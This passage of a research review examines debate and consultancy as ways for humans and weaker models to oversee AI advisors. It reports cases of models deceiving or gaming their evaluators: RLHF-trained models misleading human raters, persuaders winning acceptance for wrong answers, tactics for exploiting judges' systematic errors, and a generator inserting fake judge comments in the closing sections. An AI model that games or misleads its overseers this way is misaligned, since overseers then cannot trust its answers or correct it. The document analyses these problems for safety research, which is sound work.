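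The protocols again differed most clearly in how often judges abandoned right answers. Consultancy judges abandoned 18 of 41 (44 percent), while the 324 people who read a debate abandoned 25 of 157 (16 percent). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Judges corrected similar shares of wrong answers under the two protocols, 41 and 35 percent. A lone consultant seems able to move people toward either the right or the wrong answer, whereas a debate judge who starts out right always hears someone defend that answer.

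Consultancy judges also became more confident without becoming more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 percent, while that of the 92 debate judges rose from 58 to 68 percent.

#### Doubts about the questions

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialists checked them. At least one is open to dispute. The statement that 3D printing has enabled "the artificial fabrication of human organs" is marked true in the answer key, but a specialist might object that printed tissue is a long way from a working heart or kidney. A participant who rejected that statement counts as holding a false belief. Such errors in the answer key could make debate look somewhat less beneficial than it is.

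To test whether people apply what they learn to a related question, the researchers had 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. For example, a judge who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed might then work out whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. These judges scored 58.4 percent, and the interval of 49 to 67 percent again includes chance. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

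#### Voting and discussion

The highest human score in the study comes from voting. After the experiment, the researchers sorted 216 people who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and combined their answers without bringing them together, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, with an interval of 54 to 75 percent.

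Simple majority voting gave 62.5 percent, so weighting by confidence changed the result by only two groups out of 72. Much of the benefit of voting follows from arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). At the larger sample's accuracy of 58.6 percent, this gives 62.8 percent, almost exactly what the groups achieved.

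The same arithmetic hurts a group in which most people are wrong. In half the groups, the majority held the false general belief. With weighted voting, these groups were right 19 percent of the time before the debate and 44 percent afterwards, while the other half went from 72 to 86 percent. Adding more people to supervise an AI system won't remove a misconception that is common among them.

Discussion did even less to improve accuracy. After people talked the question over in small groups for three to ten minutes, accuracy was 62.2 percent, compared with 63.0 percent just before, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 percent.

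### AI judges with and without assigned beliefs

Both research groups also used language models as judges. Without an assigned belief, the models in Carro and colleagues' study could already answer most of the questions correctly.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
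| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Even the least accurate of the weaker AI models started almost 20 points above the average human judge, and most of the larger ones finished far above the humans. A judge that starts at 85 percent has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that it could change. This difference in starting accuracy partly explains the contrast in the paper's title between humans, who correct their judgements, and weaker AI models, which don't.

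For the three small models, much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. The researchers showed every debate in both orders. Llama was right 83 percent of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42 percent when it came second. Gemma was right 68 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. Judges swayed this much by order are hardly weighing the arguments, so these results are weak evidence about whether debate favours the truth.

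To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed models to believe either the true or the false general statement. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 4 to 20 percent. However, the instructions told the judges to set aside their general knowledge and rely only on the assigned belief and the debate. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept the false belief may just have been following instructions. People who hold a false belief have no knowledge of the right answer to suppress.

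Rahman and colleagues got a very different result from a similar method. They had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 claims in the role of each human participant, with that person's age, politics and beliefs in its instructions. After debates, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time if the debaters knew the role and 77.3 percent if they didn't. GPT-4o with no role scored 69.8 percent, and the human participants scored 70.1 percent. The researchers suggest that judges with human-like roles could help supervise frontier models.

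Giving GPT-4o these roles doesn't seem to have made it judge like the people it was imitating. After debates, it agreed with its human counterpart on 66 percent of claims, slightly less than the 68 percent without a role. Two judges who are right 78 and 70 percent of the time would agree on about 61 percent of claims even if their errors were independent. The higher accuracy is therefore evidence about how to instruct GPT-4o, not about how people with strong beliefs respond to debate.

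The same caution applies to a set of climate claims, which the researchers gave only to AI judges. About four in five of those claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80 percent.

#### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges with a mixture of assigned beliefs, since several judges might correct each other when one is unreliable. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, these rates were 54 and 5 percent, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

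Judges in the minority switched to the majority's view whether or not they were right. In panels of identical judges that didn't have to agree, a lone judge with the true belief switched more often than a lone judge with the false one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction.

During discussion, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but fell from 51 to 48 percent in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic role, so we can't tell whether the variety of models or the variety of roles helped. Larger panels weren't reliably more accurate than small ones, which makes sense if identical judges make the same mistakes.

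### When the advisor is usually right

In both studies with human judges, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time, and Carro and colleagues also balanced the judges' beliefs. Researchers can therefore observe similar numbers of judges being corrected and being misled. In ordinary supervision, however, the advisor is a capable model that is right on most questions, and the evaluator knows it. The belief that interferes with the evaluator's judgment may then be about the advisor, whatever the topic.

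Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They accurately told evaluators that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 75 percent of the questions correctly.

In the first study, each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model's answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. Participants gave their own answer, chatted freely with the model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, significantly below the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers (p = 0.007).

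The researchers examined all 72 cases in which the model's answer was wrong and the participant's final answer was right. The model was wrong on 192 questions, so participants avoided 37.5 percent of its errors. They must also have failed to accept about 18 percent of its right answers. Avoiding errors added 0.25 × 37.5 = 9.4 points to their score, and doubting right answers subtracted 0.75 × 18 = 13.5.

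In general, if the advisor is right with probability p, an evaluator does better than simple acceptance only if

(share of wrong answers rejected) / (share of right answers rejected) > p / (1 − p)

The threshold is 1 for an advisor who is right half the time, which means an evaluator only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. It rises to 3 for an advisor who is right 75 percent of the time and to 9 for one who is right 90 percent of the time. The participants rejected wrong answers about 2.1 times as often as right ones.

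Whether a judge's skepticism improves accuracy depends on how often the advisor is right. In the consultancies about COVID-19, judges rejected 37 percent of wrong answers and 16 percent of right ones, a ratio of 2.3. The consultants were right about half the time, so this gave the judges 60 percent accuracy, about ten points better than always agreeing. With the same rejection rates and an advisor who was right 75 percent of the time, they would score 72 percent, three points worse than always agreeing. In practice the rates would probably change, because people who know that an advisor is usually right have good reason to reject fewer of its answers.

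#### Seeing both sides first

Half the participants in the first study also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers before the chat. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Reading the arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave to the model's answer grew about threefold over the session, compared with about fivefold for participants who hadn't read the arguments.

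When the model was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. A supervisor mainly worried about accepting a wrong answer might still want the arguments, since they helped when the model was wrong.

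The 72 successes are less encouraging than they look. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the chat, so the participant didn't need to resist it. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several of them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently deceptive or mistaken.

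#### Research that strengthened the wrong belief

Short sessions with online volunteers may not bring out people's best work, so the second study was much more demanding. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

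| Group | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | Half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| The same, with a list of points to check | Half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The checklist didn't help. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might help.

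Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. A long answer usually contains some true statements, and participants who confirmed one of them may have taken it as support for the answer's conclusion. A later wave of participants also grew more confident in wrong answers, even though they earned a $15 bonus for each right answer on most of the questions.

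The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer were as accurate on average as the others, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answer, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is the pattern we would expect if seeing the model's answer pulls both strong and weak evaluators towards the model's own score. An organisation that shows its best evaluators the answer first may therefore make them less accurate.

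#### Knowledge the model lacks

These results seem to conflict with the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people using an assistant clearly outscored both the assistant alone and themselves unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on the MMLU exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model otherwise. A team can outscore both its members this way without anyone needing to detect an error in the model's reasoning, but the advantage shrinks as models improve and fewer questions remain that people can answer and the model can't.

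The reanalysis doesn't prove this, because people probably asked more questions when a problem was hard, and they would have done worse on hard problems however they used the assistant. But the explanation fits the later results well, because the later questions came from specialised subjects in which participants had little knowledge of their own.

At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. The human experiments on COVID-19 and on the ten technical topics were not such tests, because the researchers assigned the consultant's answer in both.

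Hiding the model's answer from evaluators would not always solve the problem, because they can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this *implicit consultancy*. For example, someone judging whether a model is honest when it claims to share its developers' goals already knows its answer. The evaluator may also have seen the model be right about nearly everything else, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true. To test whether a protocol still works in such cases, Recchia and colleagues recommend including a condition in which evaluators first read the model's own case for its answer.

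## Testing the judge against misleading arguments

A judge's accuracy in an experiment is an average over the arguments the advisors happened to produce. But an advisor that wants the judge to accept a false answer needs only one convincing argument, and it may be able to choose among many.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of arguments for false answers, and an advisor has 20 arguments for the same false answer. If the judge's mistakes on these arguments are independent, the judge rejects all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and accepts at least one with probability 64 percent. With a false acceptance rate f and n arguments, the probability that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

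| False acceptance rate | 1 argument | 5 arguments | 20 arguments | 100 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because the same judge hears all the arguments and they all support the same answer. If the judge accepts every argument on 5 percent of questions and none on the rest, the advisor gains nothing from having a choice, and the risk stays at 5 percent. If exactly one of the advisor's 20 arguments works on each question, the average acceptance rate is still 5 percent, but the advisor can always win. Real judges are probably somewhere in between. For example, if a judge accepts a quarter of the arguments on one question in five and none on the others, the average is again 5 percent, and an advisor with 20 arguments succeeds on about 20 percent of questions.

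The advisor also has to identify which argument will work. It could test its arguments on a copy of the judge or on a similar model, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters picked the most convincing of 16 drafts. In a debate, the opponent's reply may expose an argument that would have worked unanswered, so the relevant measure is how often the judge is misled after seeing the reply.

Experimenters can collect several arguments for each wrong answer and report the share of questions on which at least one deceived the judge, so they don't have to guess whether the arguments succeed independently. This is easy with an AI judge. With people, each argument would need a different judge, so an argument might succeed because the judge was gullible rather than because the argument was clever.

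### Honest and dishonest persuaders in a paid quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a persuasive advisor can sway people's answers when nobody argues against it. In the main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Each question had two options, and quiz takers were paid for right answers. 180 people worked alone, and the rest chatted with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were defending. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

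| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| People | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than people on both sides, but its lead was about three times as large when it argued for wrong answers. This may be partly because honest human persuaders already succeeded 85 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Since the persuaders defended right and wrong answers about equally often, quiz takers' overall accuracy was lower with Claude (about 71 percent) than with people (about 75 percent). Claude also made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by Youden's J (0.43 with Claude and 0.50 with people).

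Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that its advantage over them came from expressing more conviction. That conviction would be a poor reason to believe Claude, since it argued for both right and wrong answers. The model dates from 2024, so current models may well be more persuasive.

### Slanted rhetoric in a debate

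Debate is supposed to protect the judge from this kind of advisor, because an opponent can point out the flaws in a confident but false argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway people even in a debate. It used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges never saw the story, but both debaters had to keep to its facts. In one story, a necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One side accuses a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

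The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each story and 64 altered versions in which one side used slanted rhetoric. The four kinds of rhetoric involved framing, length, faulty reasoning and technical-sounding language. Each kind appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and on the side accusing the innocent suspect. After exclusions, 369 people remained. Each had judged one of the 68 debates and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the culprit.

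| Who used slanted rhetoric | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 71% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 67% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 50% |

Moving the rhetoric from one speaker to the other changed the vote by about 17 points. The researchers report half of this, 8.6 points, as the average shift towards the side using the rhetoric, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Compared with the ordinary debates, the rhetoric helped only the second speaker, by a large amount. With only 72 people in the ordinary debates, this difference between the speakers could easily be chance.

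The estimated effects of the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but only about 75 people saw each kind, and none of the effects was statistically significant alone. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that slanted rhetoric as a whole changes votes, but very weak evidence about which kind changes them most.

#### Accuracy no better than chance

The main text gives no overall accuracy, but the counts in the appendix imply that 190 of the 369 judges (51.5 percent) picked the culprit. The interval runs from about 46 to 57 percent, so the judges did no better than chance. They were right in 37 of the 72 ordinary debates (51 percent) and 153 of the 297 altered ones (52 percent). Rhetoric helped honest debaters as often as dishonest ones, so it didn't lower average accuracy. If only dishonest debaters had used it, a shift of 8.6 points would have lowered accuracy to about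 43 percent.

These debates didn't help people find the culprit even without slanted rhetoric, although the paper's title suggests that cognitive biases spoiled a method that otherwise worked. Six AI models that judged the four ordinary debates did hardly better, with 13 right verdicts out of 24. Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose as the culprit's rival in each story the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had found most suspicious on balance. They also gave both sides the same number of supporting reasons, which could make a weak case look as well supported as a strong one.

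Accuracy was 63 percent when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The paper attributes this difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences in difficulty between the stories could also explain it. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72 percent on the easiest story to 29 percent on the hardest. People may well favour the first speaker, who won about 60 percent of the votes in both pairs of stories, but four stories are too few to rule out an effect of difficulty. Running each debate in both orders would have separated the two effects.

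#### Arguments selected to work

The researchers also tested each altered debate on the six AI models before showing it to people. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the rhetoric and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to what an advisor might achieve by trying out arguments on AI judges and using the ones that work than to the effect of such rhetoric in an average debate. On that reading, the screening makes the experiment more relevant to the worst case, and the result suggests that arguments chosen for their effect on models can also sway people.

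The design probably also made the rhetoric look more effective than it would be in a real debate. The researchers altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had the chance to call an argument padded or point out a fallacy. Debate is meant to protect the judge through such rebuttals. The study tests how easily rhetoric sways a judge, but not how much a good opponent could reduce that effect.

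Judges were not good at noticing the rhetoric. In the altered debates, 55 percent reported biased argument, compared with 49 percent in the ordinary debates. The 88 judges who correctly identified the slanted side chose it less often than the others did (48 compared with 63 percent). They were no more accurate, though, because the slanted side accused the real culprit half the time. Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either, since fewer than half of the most confident judges were right.

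Judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest that directing people's attention to physical evidence might help. But in the necklace story, the physical evidence was the main argument against the real thief, so anyone it convinced would cite it and name the thief. We can't conclude from the difference in accuracy that telling people to look for physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

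### Flaws that nobody can find

An attentive judge might learn to discount rhetoric. Obfuscated arguments are a deeper problem because even the honest debater can't say where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano encountered them when testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, as they described in *Debate update* (2020). They had already changed the rules to deal with other tricks, such as using an ambiguous phrase and deciding later what it meant. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate. The copy didn't know what had been said since, so any change of meaning would show up as a contradiction. They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments.

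Debaters often have to break an argument into parts because it is too long to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning may be short for an AI system but far too long in a form that a person can check. The debaters therefore split the claim repeatedly, as in the prime-counting game described earlier, until they reach something the judge can decide.

That game always exposes a liar if the honest debater has unlimited computing power. A small change to the subject shows how it can fail otherwise. The debate is now about a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, arguing that there are none below some value and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these supporting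 claims is false. But the honest debater cannot reliably tell which, because if it could, it could find the factors by repeatedly splitting the range this way.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They were more worried by the physics questions. For every one they studied, they could build a long argument that supported a wrong answer, looked like an honest argument, and had no easily found flaw. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge hears the same exchange whether the argument is sound or flawed.

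Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in a sound argument. The judge also needs to be about 99.9 percent sure of each step to be 90 percent sure that 100 independent steps are all correct.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw, or if the conclusion would survive a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that meet either condition, partly because experts can't always spell out what they know from experience. The physics examples show that obfuscated arguments are possible, but not how often a dishonest debater would use them. Their value to a liar was less clear in free-form debates, where there are easier tactics,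 such as changing the subject. Most of the experiments described so far used short debates between models not trained to find obfuscated arguments, so good accuracy in those experiments is little reassurance that a judge could handle them.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest debater might not need to find the flaw in a misleading argument, because it can express uncertainty instead. One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover picks one claim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it into smaller claims. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

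In each round, the estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim the prover just split. The prover gains points if this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the new probabilities. The prover also earns points at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's view, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

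Suppose the prover supports a false answer with ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats this tactic, the error falls to about one point. The prover gets almost no reward because it can't find a serious mistake in the estimates.

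#### What the proof shows

The proof has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debaters can split a claim, and let ρ measure how fragile the argument is. First, an honest prover who can answer all the smaller claims and whose argument is stable has an expected payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

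(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small allowance that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. A prover who is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much as one who is always right, and lying doesn't pay.

*Stability* means that if each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. An argument in which ten steps must all be right has a ρ of 10, because ten risks of 1 percent can add up to 10 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of splits. With three splits,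 ρ^d is 64 for the drug claim and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

The protocol rejects a true answer if the only available argument for it is fragile, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. This errs on the side of caution, but it could exclude long mathematical proofs, in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer can check them, and use the protocol for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

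The proof also leaves a lot for experiments to settle. It shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find an equally good estimator some other way. The estimator's compute stays close to the prover's only when each split produces few claims, because the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is about a billion for ten claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers found and fixed the error.

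The guarantee applies on average over questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that they have proved only that the payoffs favour a prover who is usually right, not that the judge can identify the correct debater on every question. A prover could still profit from a false answer to a particular question, so even this theory gives no worst-case guarantee for a single important decision.

### Mistakes that people share

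The theory also assumes that the human verdict in the last round is correct. If people reliably get one of these final questions wrong, both debaters are scored against the wrong answer, and the estimator does best by predicting the human mistake. Consistent mistakes do more harm than occasional ones, because a dishonest debater can anticipate them and steer the debate toward them.

Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, took up this problem in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the post when they list systematic errors in human input among the problems their protocol doesn't solve. Such errors are a concern because the debaters control where the debate goes. Suppose an argument ends in 1,000 simple questions and people are wrong about 50 of them. A judge given one of these questions at random would be right 95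 percent of the time. But a debater who knows which questions people get wrong can mislead the judge by steering the debate to any one of those 50.

According to Carro and colleagues, Irving's post suggests using several judges. They also describe *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win through "judge hacking", or learning to exploit the judge's biases. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk because its members are less likely to share blind spots.

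How much a jury helps depends on how much those blind spots overlap. Suppose three jurors each get 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong and decide by majority vote.

| The jurors' mistakes | Questions the jury gets wrong |
|---|---|
| All on the same questions | 50 |
| Independent of one another | About 7 |
| Never on the same question | 0 |

If the jurors make mistakes independently, the jury's average accuracy rises from 95 to more than 99 percent, but a debater can still win by finding the seven questions that the jury gets wrong. Voting experiments such as Carro and colleagues' measure a panel's average accuracy. To test a jury against a debater who looks for its weak points, experimenters would also have to search for questions on which most jurors make the same mistake.

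## Whether accurate judging produces better-trained models

Nearly all the figures so far come from experiments in which the advisors stayed the same. When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, the advisor changes, because training makes it produce more of whatever the judge accepts. The judge's accuracy measured before training may not hold afterward.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right, makes 30 ordinary mistakes, and gives 10 wrong answers in a style that happens to convince the judge. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers, 10 percent of the ordinary mistakes, and 90 percent of the convincing wrong answers. Training then removes the ordinary mistakes, which it can do in two ways.

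| | Right answers | Ordinary mistakes | Convincing wrong answers | Accepted | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66% | 82% |
| The model learns to solve the problems | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 82% |
| The model learns the convincing style | 60 | 0 | 40 | 90% | 58% |

A developer without an answer key would see the same rise in accepted answers whether the model had learned to answer correctly or to exploit the judge's errors. The developer couldn't infer which had happened from the judge's 82 percent accuracy before training, because the outcome depends on which is easier for the model to learn. Researchers call learning to exploit systematic errors in the reward *reward hacking*.

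A poor judge can also be good enough for training. Gould, Martin and colleagues of the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) point out that a model's answers can improve even if the judge's accuracy doesn't, as long as the verdicts favour right answers on average. Suppose a judge accepts only 30 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If 80 percent of the answers are right, this judge is correct 42 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right answer is three times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Researchers have to train a model on a judge's verdicts and check its answers to find out whether the verdicts make it better.

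### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, with no opposing advisor. They trained models on QuALITY questions and programming problems because software can check the answers to both. They recruited people from universities and the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers from before and after the training.

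People's approval of the answers rose out of proportion to any gain in correctness, and they accepted more of the wrong answers. To measure the change in how often people accepted wrong answers, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, a model could look more misleading simply because it had stopped making obvious mistakes. In the invented example, the false acceptance rate of the model that learns to solve the problems rises from 30 to 90 percent, although the model is no more deceptive than before.

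The experiment is two years old, and models have changed a great deal since. But it showed early on that training models on evaluators' judgments can make those evaluators less reliable.

### Debaters trained by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested whether having an opponent changes what a model learns. Researchers at New York University first trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate human and GPT-4 debates about QuALITY stories. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each. They trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side at the end.

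Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The rewards came only from the judge, without an answer key. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained further on human verdicts, because the original sided with a consultant 72 percent of the time. They trained consultants in much the same way, but without an opponent.

Both kinds of advisor became more persuasive with training. The trained debater won 82.5 percent of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge accepted the trained consultant's assigned answer about half the time, up from 36 percent. The judge's accuracy rose by four points with the trained debaters but did not rise with the trained consultants.

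Differences in the speeches may explain this. After training, the debater quoted 96 percent more words from the story and the consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, although the consultant's change was barely statistically significant. Almost all the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. The researchers also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same advisors. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultant had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. Unsupported claims may be less effective in a debate because the judge can compare them with an opponent's evidence.

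Across all stages of training, judges were right 77 percent of the time in debate, 75 percent in double consultancy, and 68 percent in ordinary consultancy. Averaging the judge's separate verdicts on the two consultants gave 72 percent. So most of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy came from giving the judge a case for each answer. The clearest advantage of having an opponent was that more training made the judge more accurate.

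Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. The judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story. The researchers also assigned the answers the debaters argued for, so the experiment could not show whether debate makes a model more likely to choose the right answer. The debaters learned to argue better for right and wrong answers alike.

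### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues answered the question of whether accurate judging produces better-trained models for mathematics in their 2026 study at Google DeepMind. They trained one model to play two roles. As the *generator*, it writes a solution to a competition-style problem. As the *critic*, it reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. A weaker model then judges whether the final answer is correct. The judge gives eight separate verdicts, and if six of them accept the answer, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

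The trained model was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge did not learn during the experiment, and on its own it solved about 67 percent of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without a critic, so the judge saw only the solution. They also estimated a ceiling by rewarding the model according to the answer key. In the other runs, they used the key only for measurement.

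| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stayed close to the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Roughly level |

The critic added only about two percentage points, which is the 45 percent of the gap mentioned earlier.

#### Why stability matters more than the peak

Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the answers also grew weaker. With a critic, it persisted for much longer.

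Researchers with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks. Developers who rely on a judge because they have no key can't tell when that happens, and without a critic they would probably train past the peak. The practical benefit of debate could therefore be much larger than two points, depending on how far past the peak they trained.

When trained without a critic, the generator learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

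This baseline is close to the experiment Roger wanted for open consultancy. He expected training to favour true answers if they were easier to defend. But the generator learned a tactic that could get both right and wrong answers accepted, so training put less pressure on it to get the mathematics right.

Tactics like this may also be easier to learn than mathematics. Rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones much better than rewards from the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions, while a mathematical skill may help with only a few.

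#### A weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words. This left the judge barely able to solve the problems itself, and without a critic, the generator learned to exploit it even faster.

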